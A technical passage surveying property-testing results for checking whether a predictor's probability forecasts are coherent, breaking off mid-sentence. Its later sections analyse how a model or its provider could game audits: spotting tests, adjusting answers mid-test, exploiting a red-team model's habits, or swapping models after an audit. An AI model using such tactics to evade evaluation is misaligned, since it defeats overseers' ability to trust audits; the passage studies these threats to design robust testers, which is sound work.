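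Raskhodnikova (2025), in *Sublinear Algorithms*, presents a version in which each check compares only two forecasts. It links the middle week to every other week, then does the same within each half, and so on. This gives at most n log₂ n links, and any two weeks are joined by one link or by two links through a week between them. By the same reasoning as before, weeks that appear in no violated link are in order among themselves. A list at distance ε therefore has at least εn weeks that appear in violated links, and so at least εn/2 violated links. If the tester draws links at random, the violation rate is at least ε/(2 log₂ n). For either of the two faulty predictors, that is at least 1 in 40, compared with 1 in 999 for the wrong choice of pairs.

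Real testers allow a tolerance, which weakens the conclusion slightly. If the tester ignores drops of τ or less, the forecast for i may exceed the one for k by τ, and the one for k may exceed the one for j by τ, so forecasts for good weeks may be out of order by up to 2τ. The test still catches any predictor in which a share ε of the answers must change to remove all drops larger than 2τ.

### When small errors don't matter

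Counting how many answers must change treats the two faulty predictors as equally bad, but in the swapped list no forecast is more than 0.001 lower than an earlier one, so a user would hardly notice the fault. *Lp-Testing* (Berman, Raskhodnikova and Yaroslavtsev, 2014) instead measures distance by how much the forecasts must change. The average change is 0.25 for the two-block list and 0.0005 for the swapped list.

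The number of queries needed then no longer depends on the length of the list. Any cut-off turns the forecasts into a list of 1s and 0s, with 1 for each forecast that reaches the cut-off and 0 for each that doesn't. Berman and colleagues prove that the average movement needed equals the share of these 1s and 0s that would have to change, averaged over all cut-offs. So if the average movement is ε, at least a share ε must change at some cut-off. At that cut-off, the earliest 1s, making up a share ε/2 of the list, all come before the latest 0s, making up the same share, because otherwise fewer changes would repair the list. A random sample that includes a forecast from each group contains a violation, which the tester can see without knowing the cut-off.

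For an average movement of 0.25, 28 random forecasts are enough for 95% confidence, whether the list has a thousand entries or a million. For an average movement of 0.05, 146 are enough. The binary-search tester uses an extra factor of log n queries to catch small rearrangements like the swapped list. If only substantial errors in probabilities matter, plain random draws are enough for this rule.

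Berman and colleagues also give tolerant testers, which must accept a predictor if a small average change to its forecasts would make them coherent. These testers suit systems whose answers are slightly noisy, and for a list, the number of queries they need doesn't depend on the list's length either.

### Sets of events

Deadlines have a single order, but implications between questions can branch. For example, we could ask about any set of countries chosen from a list of 30, "Is it more likely than not that at least one of these will default on its debt by 2035?" There are 2³⁰ sets, or about a billion questions, and n countries would give 2ⁿ. If the correct answer for a set is "yes", it stays "yes" when a country is added. Computer scientists call a yes-or-no function with this property a monotone Boolean function.

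The simplest tester picks a random set and a random country, and compares the answers with and without that country. If a share ε of all answers must change to make the function monotone, each check finds a violation with probability at least ε/n, where n is the number of countries. The proof repairs the function one country at a time, swapping the two answers wherever adding the country turns "yes" into "no". Goldreich shows that these swaps never increase the number of violations that involve any other country, so the function is monotone after all n countries have been repaired. Each swap changes two answers, so a function that needs many changes must have started with many violations. With 30 countries and ε = 0.1, the violation rate is at least 1 in 300, and about 900 checks will find a violation with 95% probability.

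Some predictors come close to the worst case. If a predictor answers "no" whenever a set contains one particular country and "yes" otherwise, half its answers must change to make it coherent, but only 1 check in 30 involves that country. Checks that add about five countries at once would find a violation about one time in six. But a predictor that answers "yes" exactly when the set has an odd number of countries never fails a check that adds an even number. The best known tester therefore picks the number of countries to add at random from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its chance of finding a violation is about ε²/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so it needs about √n/ε² queries. This is fewer than the simple tester needs only if n is larger than about 1/ε², or 100 countries for ε = 0.1.

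*Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proved that no tester can do much better. For any constant c above zero, there is a fixed distance at which testing takes at least about n^(1/2 − c) queries, even with adaptive queries and two-sided error. The best earlier lower bound was about n^(1/3).

The new proof builds on an older construction that divides the sets into a vast number of random regions. Within each region, the answer depends on one secret country. Adding that country turns "no" into "yes" in the monotone version and "yes" into "no" in the faulty version. A tester can't tell the versions apart until it has queried two sets in the same region, only one of which contains the secret country. Changing many more than √n countries at once usually leads out of the region, so each query seems to rule out only about √n of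 the n candidates. However, a tester can rule out more per query in the older construction by first finding countries that don't affect membership of the region and then varying those freely. The new proof removes nearly all of that advantage by nesting regions inside regions over many levels.

The query bounds are higher for probabilities than for yes-or-no answers. *Isoperimetric Inequalities for Real-Valued Functions with Applications to Monotonicity Testing* (2020) gives a tester that needs about r√n/ε² or n/ε queries, whichever is smaller, where r is the number of different values the predictor can give. A predictor that answers in whole percentages has 101 values. The first figure is then smaller only if there are more than 10,000 countries, and the extra factor of 1/ε raises that threshold further. The paper also proves that, at a fixed distance, one-sided testers that choose their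 queries in advance can't improve on this by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

Testers can also miss violations of monotonicity when "yes" answers are rare. If a predictor outputs "yes" for only one set in a million, changing those answers to "no" makes it monotone, so any tester is allowed to accept it however the "yes" answers are arranged. *Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024) measures distance relative to the number N of "yes" answers rather than the number of all sets, and gives the tester random examples of "yes" answers. Testers need about log N queries to meet this stricter standard.

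### Random samples instead of chosen queries

The binary-search tester has to choose which weeks to ask about, but sometimes a tester has only a log of questions that other people asked. It can then detect the swapped predictor only if the log contains both members of some pair, which is the same problem as finding two people in a room with the same birthday. A random sample of about 75 of the 1,000 forecasts will contain such a pair with 95% probability.

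That is far fewer than the 3,000 random pairs needed before, because the tester can compare every forecast in the sample with every other, which gives 2,775 checks from 75 answers. A tester with a limited query budget should therefore count questions rather than checks, and reuse each answer as often as the rule allows. Random samples still scale worse than chosen queries. For a million forecasts, the tester needs about 2,450 random answers, while five binary searches need 105.

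*Property Testing on Linked Lists* (Afshani, Matulef and Wilkinson, 2013) studies a tester that can draw a random entry and then step to the next one. It needs about n^(1/3) queries, compared with √n when the tester can only draw random entries and log n when it can choose any entry. The tester takes short walks from random starting points to find drops between neighbours. If the drops are too rare for the walks to find, the list consists of long ordered runs, and a random sample will show that the runs overlap.

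We can convert many testers into sample-based ones, which use randomly sampled answers instead of choosing their questions. Suppose a tester asks q questions, and the predictor's n answers contain about n separate groups of q that would each expose it as incoherent. If a sample includes each answer with probability p, it contains all of a given group with probability p^q. To contain about one whole group on average, the sample needs p = n^(−1/q), or about n^(1 − 1/q) answers. For a million answers, that is a sample of 1,000 if q is 2 and about 63,000 if q is 5.

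The real proof is harder because the groups may overlap. Every group might include the same few answers, which the sample will probably lack. For one-sided testers, Fischer and colleagues therefore look for groups that overlap only in a common core. The tester tries every possible value for the missing core and rejects if each one leads to a contradiction. Their result covers non-adaptive testers with a constant number of queries. In *A Structural Theorem for Local Algorithms*, Dall'Agnol, Gur and Lachish (2020) extended it to adaptive testers, with a sample of n^(1 − 1/O(q² log² q)) answers and a distance of 2ε instead of ε. They also showed that no general conversion can achieve n^(1 − 1/o(q)), so for some properties a tester that can't choose its queries needs more answers. The theorem is useful only if q is very small, because for a tester that uses log n queries, like the binary search,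 it allows a sample about as large as the whole list.

With sample-based testing, though, the same sample can be used to test many rules at once, and the number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. Fischer and colleagues also point out that whoever supplies the answers can't tell which property the tester is checking.

A tester may also have a large stock of natural questions and choose among them. *Active Property Testing* (Balcan, Blais and colleagues, 2011) introduced this model because invented queries are often meaningless. A researcher can order a medical test for a real patient, but can't ask whether the same patient would be ill if she were 20 years older. How much choosing helps depends on the property. Testing whether a function outputs "yes" on at most d separate ranges of a number takes a constant number of queries if the tester chooses them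 from the stock, and about √d if they are random samples. Choosing hardly helps to distinguish a function that copies one of its n inputs from a random function, which takes about log n queries either way.

### When the query distribution is unknown

The results for sets of countries count every set equally. But users may ask mostly about a few kinds of sets, and ε should give more weight to those. *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of guarantee. A distribution-specific tester is reliable only if the questions that matter follow an assumed distribution, such as the uniform one. A distribution-free tester works for every distribution, even though its only information about the distribution comes from random samples.

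Testing whether a function is monotone takes about √n queries under the uniform distribution, but exponentially many in n if the distribution can be anything. To see why, suppose users ask about a huge number of different sets, and the predictor's answer on each set contradicts its answer on only one other. A random sample of user questions will almost never include both sets in a contradictory pair. The tester can't easily guess the missing set either, because a typical set is contained in exponentially many larger ones. Checking first whether the distribution is uniform doesn't help, because that also takes exponentially many samples.

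A distribution-robust tester can abstain as well as accept or reject. With high probability, it must not reject a function that has the property or accept one that is far from having it under the real distribution. It may abstain only if the assumption about the distribution is false. The table gives the numbers of queries that Chen and colleagues report, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Where ε doesn't appear, it is fixed.

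| Property and type of tester | Distribution-specific | Distribution-robust | Distribution-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone, queries chosen in advance | √n | between 2^(n^(1/4)) and 2^(√n) | exponential in n |
| "Yes" if every condition on a fixed list holds, adaptive queries | 1/ε | 1/ε | n^(1/3) |
| The same, random samples only | log n | log n | n |
| First matching if-then rule decides, adaptive queries | 1/ε | 1/ε | between √n and n^(11/12) |
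| "Yes" on at most k ranges of a number, queries chosen in advance | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε⁴ | at least √k |

For most of these properties, letting the tester abstain protects against a wrong assumption with little or no increase in the number of queries. The exception is monotonicity, the only one of these properties that is itself a coherence rule. Even a tester that only has to detect when its assumption could lead to a wrong answer needs exponentially many queries if it chooses them all in advance. Chen and colleagues leave open whether an adaptive tester could need far fewer.

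Their method for monotonicity fits a monotone function to the predictor's answers under the uniform distribution. It then compares this function with the predictor on questions drawn from real use and on uniform ones. The tester accepts if both comparisons show a good match, rejects if both show a poor one, and abstains if they disagree. A monotone predictor matches the fitted function on uniform questions, so if the match is poor in real use, the tester abstains rather than rejects. A predictor that is far from monotone in real use can't match any monotone function there, so the tester won't accept it.

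### Which coherence rules the theorems cover

Property testing covers monotonicity best. The results for a line apply to deadlines, thresholds such as "at least 2 °C of warming", and any other chain of questions in which each implies the next. They also extend to grids, which combine several such scales. For example, the probability of an earthquake of at least magnitude m within x kilometres of Tokyo by date t can only rise with x and t and fall with m. Testing d scales with n steps each takes about (d log n)/ε queries, so a billion questions on three scales of 1,000 steps take only three times as many queries as the 1,000 questions on one scale, up to a constant factor.

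Raskhodnikova gives a general condition for the method of linked pairs to work on a list. The rule must be a condition on pairs, it must be transitive (if it holds for x and y and for y and z, it holds for x and z), and any partial list that obeys it must extend to a complete one. Allowing a tolerance breaks transitivity, which is why the binary search loses a factor of two.

For two other rules, random checks are already a property tester. If a predictor answers 1,000 paraphrases of one question and a share ε of the answers must change to make them all equal, two answers drawn at random will differ with probability at least ε. For a list of separate events and their negations, each broken pair can be repaired by changing one of its two answers, so the violation rate is exactly 2ε. Additivity is closely related to linearity, which has its own testers.

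None of these theorems covers the conditional rule P(A|B)P(B) = P(B|A)P(A), or full coherence over questions with many different logical relations. The probabilities of the 1,000 outcomes at 0.002 each add up to 2, but every check on 500 or fewer of them passes. A predictor can also pass a monotonicity test and still violate additivity.

The theorems are even harder to apply to open-ended questions in natural language. They assume that the tester has a complete list of questions, knows the logical relations among them, and gets one fixed answer to each. There is no complete list of everything a user might ask a language model, and often nobody knows whether one statement implies another. We also don't know the distribution of real questions, and for monotonicity that alone can make the number of queries needed exponential. A tester can still get a full guarantee for a structured family of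 questions, such as the 1,000 Mars deadlines, but it covers only the answers to those questions as the tester worded them.

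## From small local violations to a nearby coherent forecast

Suppose a predictor gives a probability to every event built from a finite list of outcomes. Each additivity check compares only three of its answers. Real predictors rarely pass exactly, so a tester needs to know what follows if a predictor nearly passes every check.

Small errors can accumulate if we repair a predictor in the obvious way, by keeping its probabilities for single outcomes and adding them up to get the rest. Suppose 1,000 outcomes are equally likely and a predictor rounds every answer to the nearest 0.01. Each single outcome has probability 0.001, which rounds to 0, so the repaired forecast gives 0 to every event, even the certain one. Yet no additivity check on the predictor is off by more than 0.01, and the unrounded forecast is within 0.005 of every answer.

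Kalton and Roberts proved in 1983 that a good repair always exists. Let f(A) be the predictor's answer for event A, with f = 0 for the impossible event, and let Δ be the largest violation of additivity, so that

|f(A) + f(B) − f(A or B)| ≤ Δ for all disjoint A and B (events that can't both happen).

Then there is an additive measure μ, which satisfies the rule exactly, such that |f(A) − μ(A)| ≤ KΔ for every event A. The constant K does not depend on the number of outcomes.

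Nobody knows the smallest value of K that works. Kalton and Roberts showed that 44.5 is large enough, and Bondarenko, Prymak and Radchenko reduced this to 38.8 in 2013. Ho and Kania, in *A New Bound for the Kalton-Roberts Constant* (June 2026), reduced it to 18.71. They used ChatGPT to generate ideas that led to a preliminary bound of 20.5, and then improved on that themselves.

A related rule, modularity, also covers events that overlap: f(A) + f(B) = f(A or B) + f(A and B). Feige, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2016), in *Approximate Modularity Revisited*, proved that if this equation holds to within Δ for every pair of events, some linear function is within 12.65Δ of f on every event. Here, a linear function is an additive measure plus a constant, so it may give the impossible event a value other than 0.

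### What the bound means for a forecast

If Δ = 0.01, some additive measure is within 0.187 of every answer. This measure may be signed, with negative weight on some outcomes, so it may not be a probability distribution.

We can turn the measure into a probability distribution by setting its negative weights to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Let D be the largest difference between the measure and the forecast on any event. The outcomes with negative weight together form an event, and the forecast for that event is at least 0, so their total weight is at least −D. Removing them and rescaling therefore leaves the measure within 2D of the forecast on every event. For Δ = 0.01, this gives a coherent forecast within about 0.37 of every answer.

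This guarantee is weak, and it becomes trivial when Δ exceeds about 0.027, because the bound is then above 1 and any two forecasts are within 1 of each other. Paleka and colleagues use a tolerance that lets the probabilities of two exclusive outcomes sum to 110%, which is far too loose for the theorem to be useful.

Better proofs may lower the constant, but not below 3. Gnacik, Guzik and Kania (2020), in *Approximate Modularity*, found a function that shows this. They divide the outcomes into many large groups and give each event a value:

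- 0 if it is the impossible event;
- 3 if it contains at least one whole group and at least one outcome from every other group;
- 1 otherwise.

Two disjoint events can't both have the value 3, because one would contain a whole group, leaving the other with no outcomes from it. So no additivity check is off by more than 1. For each group, take an event of value 3 that consists of the whole group and one outcome of almost no weight from each of the others. Any additive measure divides its total among the groups, so if there are many groups, at least one of these events gets a measure close to 0 instead of 3.

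We can turn this function into a forecast by multiplying it by 0.01 and adding 0.97 times any probability distribution. The result has Δ = 0.01, and with enough outcomes, no coherent forecast is much closer to it than 0.03. With ten groups of ten outcomes, the nearest coherent forecast is at least 0.023 away.

### Why the constant does not grow

The proof shows that a large gap between f and the nearest measure would require more total value than the events can hold. It works as follows:

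1. Subtract the nearest additive measure from f, which leaves every violation unchanged. Let M be the largest remaining value, positive or negative. Some events are overpriced by M and others underpriced by M. Ho and Kania's argument starts from weights on these events for which every outcome has the same total weight in overpriced events as in underpriced ones. This is a Dutch book: an arbitrageur who sells the first kind and buys the second has payoffs that always cancel, and keeps M per unit staked.
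2. Combine the overpriced events with the complements of the underpriced ones, or the reverse. This gives a list of N events whose average mispricing is at least M − Δ, in which no outcome belongs to more than half the events.
3. Cut each event into five pieces and reassemble the pieces into only 5N/7 events, each made of seven disjoint pieces. Feige and colleagues show that a suitable plan exists. It comes from an expander graph, a sparse network in which every small set of points has many neighbours, so the copies of each outcome can all go to different new events.
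4. Compare the totals. Cutting uses the additivity rule four times per old event, and joining uses it six times per new event, so the total changes by at most about 8.3NΔ. The old total was at least N(M − Δ), and the new one is at most 5NM/7. Therefore M is at most 32.5Δ.

The number of events cancels in the last step. Ho and Kania get from 32.5 to 18.71 by first replacing the events with intersections of several events. Each outcome then belongs to a smaller share of the list, which allows networks with fewer connections.

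The theorem shows that a nearby measure exists, but finding it can be much harder. Feige and colleagues cite a result that, for functions within Δ of a linear one, a method limited to polynomially many queries can produce a reconstruction that is wrong by about Δ√n/log n, where n is the number of outcomes. Their own method uses on the order of n queries, and its error is at most about Δ√n.

### Random checks of linearity

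Kalton and Roberts assume that every check nearly passes, whereas Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993) asked what follows if most random checks pass exactly. Their linearity test applies to yes-or-no answers. In the earlier example with 30 countries, we could choose any of the roughly one billion sets S of countries and ask, "Will an odd number of the countries in S default on their debt by 2035?"

Let S and T be two sets of countries, and let S ⊕ T contain the countries that are in exactly one of them. If the predictor answers every question from one fixed list of defaulting countries, its answer for S ⊕ T must be "yes" if its answers for S and T differ, and "no" if they agree. This is because adding the number of defaulting countries in S to the number in T counts those in both sets twice, which doesn't affect whether the total is odd. The test draws S and T at random and checks this rule with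 three questions.

The lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) state that if a random check passes with probability at least 1 − ε, the answers match some linear function on at least a share 1 − ε of the inputs. Here, a linear function corresponds to a fixed list of defaulting countries. The violation rate is therefore at least as large as the distance from the property, however many countries there are. If 299 random checks all pass, we can be 95% confident that the predictor's answers fit a single list on at least 99% of the billion sets.

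The remaining 1% is still more than ten million sets, and the test gives no guarantee about any of them.

### Self-correction

For a particular question, a tester can do better by recomputing the answer from other answers, which is called self-correction. To check the answer for S, the tester draws a random set X, asks about X and S ⊕ X, and combines the two replies by the rule above.

This works because each of the two questions, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the billion, as Arora, Kelman and Meir (2024) point out in *On Optimal Testing of Linearity*. If 1% of all answers are wrong, each recomputation is wrong at most 2% of the time, even if the direct answer for S is wrong. The majority of three recomputations is wrong about 0.1% of the time.

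Suppose a predictor gives one false answer and answers everything else correctly. Random linearity tests would need about a billion checks to find the false answer with 95% probability. A tester who already suspects the answer to that question can expose the contradiction with three queries and recompute the right answer from the predictor's other answers. To make this recomputation fail, the predictor would have to falsify a large share of those other answers, and random checks would then detect the problem quickly.

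This assumes that the predictor answers X and S ⊕ X as it would any other question. A predictor given both can compute S.

### From yes-or-no answers to probabilities

Self-correction is harder when the answers are probabilities. In *Local decoding and testing of polynomials over grids*, Bafna, Srinivasan and Sudan (2017) studied functions that assign a real number to every set, including probability forecasts. Their tester picks a random event and randomly divides the outcomes into a fixed number of groups. It then queries every event formed by choosing some of the groups and flipping whether each of their outcomes is in the original event. The answers must fit a linear function exactly. The number of queries depends on ε but not on the number of outcomes.

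However, this test counts every event equally, which makes it poorly suited to forecasts. With 1,000 outcomes, fewer than one in a billion events contain under 400 or over 600 outcomes. A predictor could be wrong about all of these events, including every event with just one outcome, and the test could still accept it.

For a single outcome a, self-correction still works. The tester picks a random event A that doesn't include a, and computes P(A or a) − P(A). But Bafna and colleagues proved that no fixed number of queries is enough for events in general. A random event agrees with a given event E on about half the outcomes. If we score each agreement as +1 and each disagreement as −1, random events total about 0, while E itself totals n, the number of outcomes. Combining a few small totals to reach n requires very large weights, whose size is limited by the number of queries. The tester therefore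 needs at least about log n/log log n queries. *Local Correction of Linear Functions over the Boolean Cube* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2024) nearly matches this bound with a method that takes about log n queries and works even if almost a quarter of the answers are wrong.

A tester can avoid this limit by asking for prices of contracts instead of probabilities of events. A contract pays a stated amount for each outcome, and its coherent price is the expected payment. *Constant query LCCs over the reals* (Dvir, 2026) presents a construction, found by ChatGPT Astra, for contracts that pay whole numbers of dollars. If at most 1 in 24 prices is wrong, three queries are enough to recompute any price. The construction disproved Dvir's conjecture that no such scheme could exist for real numbers. But the payments have to cover an enormous range. By Dvir's formula, ten outcomes require contracts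 that pay up to about 6.6 trillion dollars.

Fleming and Yoshida (2019), in *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n*, allow payments of any real number, positive or negative. Their tester first checks additivity on contracts with payments drawn from a normal distribution. It then draws contracts p from the distribution that matters to users and compares each price f(p) with a self-corrected price,

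g(p) = k × the most common value of [f(p/k − x) + f(x)],

where x is a random contract from the normal distribution. The whole number k makes p/k so small that p/k − x has almost the same distribution as x.

The tester doesn't need the users' distribution in advance, because only the final comparison uses it. In monotonicity testing, by contrast, an unknown distribution can make the number of queries exponential. The users' distribution may even be limited to ordinary events, which are contracts that pay 1 or 0. The tester needs about (1/ε) log(1/ε) queries, however many outcomes there are, and Arora, Kelman and Meir reduced this to about 1/ε. If the tester can only use randomly sampled contracts, it needs on the order of n of them.

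This is hard to use on a real predictor for two reasons. The predictor has to price strange contracts, such as one that pays 37 cents if one candidate wins and costs its owner $1.20 if another does. It also has to be exactly additive, so rounding alone would make it fail. *Low Degree Testing over the Reals* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2022) gives a version that accepts any function within α of an additive one. But it is only guaranteed to reject if a share ε of the answers are wrong by more than 21,015 × R × n^1.5 × α, where R is the radius of a ball that contains nearly all the contracts users ask about. For events on ten outcomes, R can be √10, and the permitted error is then about two million times α. To detect errors of 0.1, the tester would need answers accurate to about 0.00000005. The Kalton–Roberts constant is much smaller and doesn't grow with n, but that theorem applies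 only if every check nearly passes.

### The largest violation or the violation rate

| | Small largest violation | Small violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| What follows | Every answer is close to a coherent forecast | Most answers fit one linear function exactly |
| Small errors in every answer | Allowed | Usually count as violations |
| One badly wrong answer | Ruled out | Allowed |
| How the tester can establish it | Check every case, or prove that none is worse | A few hundred random checks for ε = 0.01, in the yes-or-no case |

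Suppose a predictor is coherent on all events built from 30 outcomes, except that it gives probability 0.95 to one event that should get 0.05. The largest violation is 0.9, so the Kalton–Roberts theorem gives no useful bound for this predictor, although all but one of its billion answers are coherent. Random checks would correctly show that most of the answers fit together.

Checking additivity exhaustively on 30 outcomes requires comparing about 100 trillion pairs of disjoint events. It also requires the predictor's answers for all of the roughly one billion events, and a tester who had those could compute the exact distance to the nearest coherent forecast with a linear program. The theorem is more useful when a bound on Δ comes from knowing how the predictor works, for instance that it rounds a coherent forecast, or from a search that provably covers every case. An ordinary adversarial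 search doesn't provide such a bound, because it may miss the largest violation.

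## Predictors that anticipate the test

The guarantees so far assume that the predictor's answers don't depend on the test. This assumption can fail if the provider, the company that runs the predictor, learns how the tester works and adjusts the answers. It can also fail if the model has learned during training what tests look like.

How much a test can guarantee depends on what the predictor or its provider knows about it. If they know only the query distribution, a careful tester can get almost as strong a guarantee as if they knew nothing. If they see the queries as they arrive and can change later answers, some tests still work and others become impossible. If they can tell a test from ordinary use, every guarantee applies only to the predictor's behaviour in tests.

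### Knowing the query distribution

Suppose a tester divides the possible checks into 1,000 families, such as negation checks about elections or deadline checks about space travel, and can test only 50 of them. The predictor has a contradiction in exactly one family. Testing that family always reveals the contradiction, which would do the same harm in any family. The provider knows how the tester chooses families, but not which ones the tester will pick. Game theorists call this an inspection game.

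If the tester draws the 50 families uniformly, the chance of catching the contradiction is 50/1,000, or 5%, wherever it lies. A plan that gives families unequal chances does worse against a provider who knows it. The chances must add up to 50, so raising some above 5% pushes others below it, and the contradiction may lie in one of those families. For example, a tester who always includes 25 favourite families and draws the other 25 from the remaining 975 will catch a contradiction outside the favourites only 2.6% of the time. If the tester publishes a fixed list of 50 families, the chance of catching a contradiction in any other family is zero.

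No plan can guarantee the tester more than a 5% chance of finding the contradiction. If the contradiction is equally likely to lie in any of the 1,000 families, every way of choosing 50 finds it with probability 5%. Looking at earlier results before choosing the next family doesn't help, because after a clean result the remaining families are still equally likely to contain the contradiction. So 5% is both the highest chance the tester can guarantee and the lowest chance to which the provider can limit the tester. The minimax theorem, also used in the proof about guaranteed profits, shows that these two limits are equal in every finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss.

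Computer scientists use a version of this argument, Yao's minimax principle, to prove that no randomised tester can succeed at a given task with q queries. They look for a random way of generating predictors that defeats every fixed plan of q queries. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (Ben-Eliezer, Kelman et al., 2023) uses the principle to prove that some properties take more queries to test if the answers can change during the test.

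The guarantees for random samples and property testers hold even if the provider knows the query distribution, as long as the tester keeps the drawn queries secret until the predictor's answers are fixed. A test plan based on a guess about where contradictions lie has no such guarantee.

A single contradiction among 1,000 families is hard to find by any method, and 50 uniform draws have only a five percent chance of finding it. The tester would have to test 950 families for a 95% chance. If 57 families contain contradictions, 50 uniform draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

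Repeating the audit also helps. If the contradiction stays in one place, a tester who checks 50 new families every month will find it within 20 months. But if the provider can move it after each audit, it could move to a family that has already been tested. The tester then has to draw from all 1,000 families every time, and needs 59 audits for a 95% chance of finding it.

Uniform drawing is no longer best if some contradictions do more harm than others. Suppose a contradiction does 10 units of harm in 100 of the families and 1 unit in the other 900, and the tester wants to minimize the worst-case expected harm from an undetected contradiction. Uniform drawing leaves 9.5 units. Drawing in proportion to harm gives each of the 100 more harmful families a 26% chance of being tested and leaves 7.4. Using all 50 tests on those families raises their chance to 50% and leaves 5, which is the minimum.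 However, a clean result from this last plan gives no evidence about the other 900 families.

### Red-team models have habits

A red-team model generates some questions often and others almost never, even if its choices seem unpredictable. Those frequencies are a query distribution, and anyone with a copy of the model or enough of its past questions can estimate them, even if nobody has written them down. Suppose a red-team model uses 45 of its 50 tests on 100 families and spreads the other five evenly over the remaining 900. Each of those 900 then has about a 0.6% chance of being tested, one ninth of the 5% chance it would have if the tests were drawn uniformly.

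Training can exploit these habits even if nobody intends it to. If a developer trains a predictor on the contradictions that a red-team model finds, the training may fix only those kinds of contradiction. The same red-team model will then find little, but this will be weak evidence that the predictor is coherent on the kinds of check that the red-team model seldom runs.

A tester can guard against this by drawing 25 families uniformly at random and letting the red-team model select the other 25. Every family then has at least a 2.5% chance of being tested, which is half the best possible guarantee.

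At least one company has reportedly learned a tester's habits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. To find scams, Japanese regulators searched the library for particular keywords and celebrities' names. Meta monitored these searches, repeatedly ran them itself and deleted the scams it found in Japan, which was cheaper than vetting all its advertisers. The regulators' searches then misrepresented what users saw.

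### Changing answers during the test

Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma proposed the standard model of a test in which later answers can change. The predictor starts with a fixed answer to every question. Each time the tester gets an answer, an adversary who has seen all the queries so far may change or erase the answers to t questions. The tester must still determine whether the original answers had the property being tested or were far from having it. If t is less than 1, the adversary may change or erase one answer every few queries.

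Linearity remains testable in this model. In the earlier example with 30 countries, the ordinary test queries two random sets, S and T, and then S ⊕ T, the countries in exactly one of them. An adversary who has seen S and T can change the answer for S ⊕ T before the tester queries it. Arora and colleagues note that a tester who uses only such triples needs on the order of t queries, because with fewer the adversary can change the answer for every new combination as it arises.

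Ben-Eliezer and colleagues avoid this by leaving many possibilities open for the last question:

1. Ask about a reserve of random sets, for instance 20.
2. Pick half of them at random.
3. Ask about the countries that belong to an odd number of the picked sets. For a linear predictor, this answer follows from the ones already given.

A reserve of 20 sets allows 184,756 different last questions. If the adversary can change 100 answers after each query, it can spoil at most 2,000 of these in the first round, or about 1%, and it doesn't know which question the tester will pick. Each individual question is also equally likely to be any of the billion, so the adversary can't usefully change answers in advance.

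Combining more sets also makes each round more likely to reveal a contradiction. If 10% of the answers must change to make the predictor linear, a triple fails with probability at least 10%, and a combination of ten sets fails with probability at least 43%. Six rounds, or 126 queries, will catch such a predictor with more than 95% probability, even if the adversary saves up its changes for the best moment. Without an adversary, triples would need 87 queries to pass 95%. In general, the number of queries needed grows only with the logarithm of t.

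Arora and colleagues extended this almost to the highest rate of change at which any test could work. When t is very large, their tester uses random samples, which an adversary can't predict, instead of choosing its questions. But if t is more than 20ε² times the number of possible questions, no tester works. For 30 countries and ε = 0.1, that is about 215 million changes per query, or a fifth of all the answers. Any tester needs at least about 1/ε queries to detect a fault of size ε, and an adversary this fast can remove the fault by then.

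Checks on deadline forecasts are much easier for an adversary to defeat. In the predictor that swaps every two neighbouring weeks in its 1,000 Mars forecasts, each week's forecast contradicts only one other. When the tester asks about week 499, the adversary changes the forecast for week 500 to match. With one change per query, the tester can ask about all 1,000 weeks and never see a later week get a lower forecast.

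An adversary that can save its changes needs even fewer. Suppose only 100 of the 1,000 weeks belong to swapped pairs, so 5% of the forecasts must change. A tester who doesn't know where the pairs are will hit one about once in ten queries, so about one change per ten queries is enough to hide them all. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove a sharp threshold for testing whether a list is in order. If the adversary gets less than about ε changes per query, the test takes no more queries than usual, up to a constant factor. If it gets more than a larger constant times ε, no number of queries is enough. An adversary that must use each change immediately can prevent testing only if it gets at least one per query.

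The two properties differ in how many contradictions each wrong answer causes. A wrong answer about a set of countries conflicts with a vast number of combinations of other answers, and the adversary can't change them all, but a wrong forecast in the swapped list conflicts with only one other forecast.

Asking two questions at once solves most of the problem for deadlines. If the predictor has to answer both before the adversary can change anything, the tester can use the usual number of queries and still tolerate nearly as many changes per pair as a constant fraction of the list's length. With a language model, the tester has to ask the two questions in separate sessions run in parallel. Putting both in one prompt would make matters worse, because the model could adjust one answer to fit the other.

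The tester also needs plenty of randomness. Kelman, Linder and Raskhodnikova (2024) point out in *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing* that a tester that makes no random choices always fails, because the adversary can erase every answer the tester will ask for after the first. They also prove that if a tester can test a property using r random bits against one erasure per query, then r queries are enough to test the same property without an adversary. Choosing one of 1,024 prepared question lists uses ten random bits, so a tester that does this can test only properties that take ten queries or fewer without an adversary, however long the lists are.

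Kelman and colleagues show that repetition can protect a test. If the tested object contains many copies of each answer, the tester can ask for a random copy, and the adversary can't change them all. Paraphrases of a question would give a language model's tester the same protection only if changing the answer to one left the answers to the others unchanged, but a model that understands the question will probably change them together.

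A language model that can see the whole conversation is a stronger opponent than these theorems allow. It computes each answer when the question arrives, so an earlier question can influence any number of later answers. If its answers so far are coherent, they fit some probability distribution, and the probability which that distribution gives the next event is a coherent answer to the next question. Finding such an answer may take a lot of computation, but it is easy for small checks. For example, after answering 0.7 for an event, the model can stay coherent by answering 0.3 for its negation. A predictor could therefore pass every check in one conversation, however many questions are asked, and still contradict itself when two users ask the same questions separately.

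### Replacing the model after the audit

A provider may also answer every query honestly and change the model afterwards. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies this case for demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires a yes-or-no classifier to output "yes" for the same share of people in two groups.

Before the audit, the platform tells the auditor what class of model it uses, such as decision trees. The auditor then chooses queries one at a time, and may use earlier answers to choose later queries. The platform answers them with its current model. After the audit, the platform may switch to any other model in the class that gives the same answers to the audited queries. It has to keep those answers because the auditor could repeat the queries.

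The auditor wants to know how much the gap between the groups could differ between two models that both fit the audited answers. The gap runs from −1 to 1, so the difference can't exceed 2. If the class contains every possible function, the theorem gives the largest difference as

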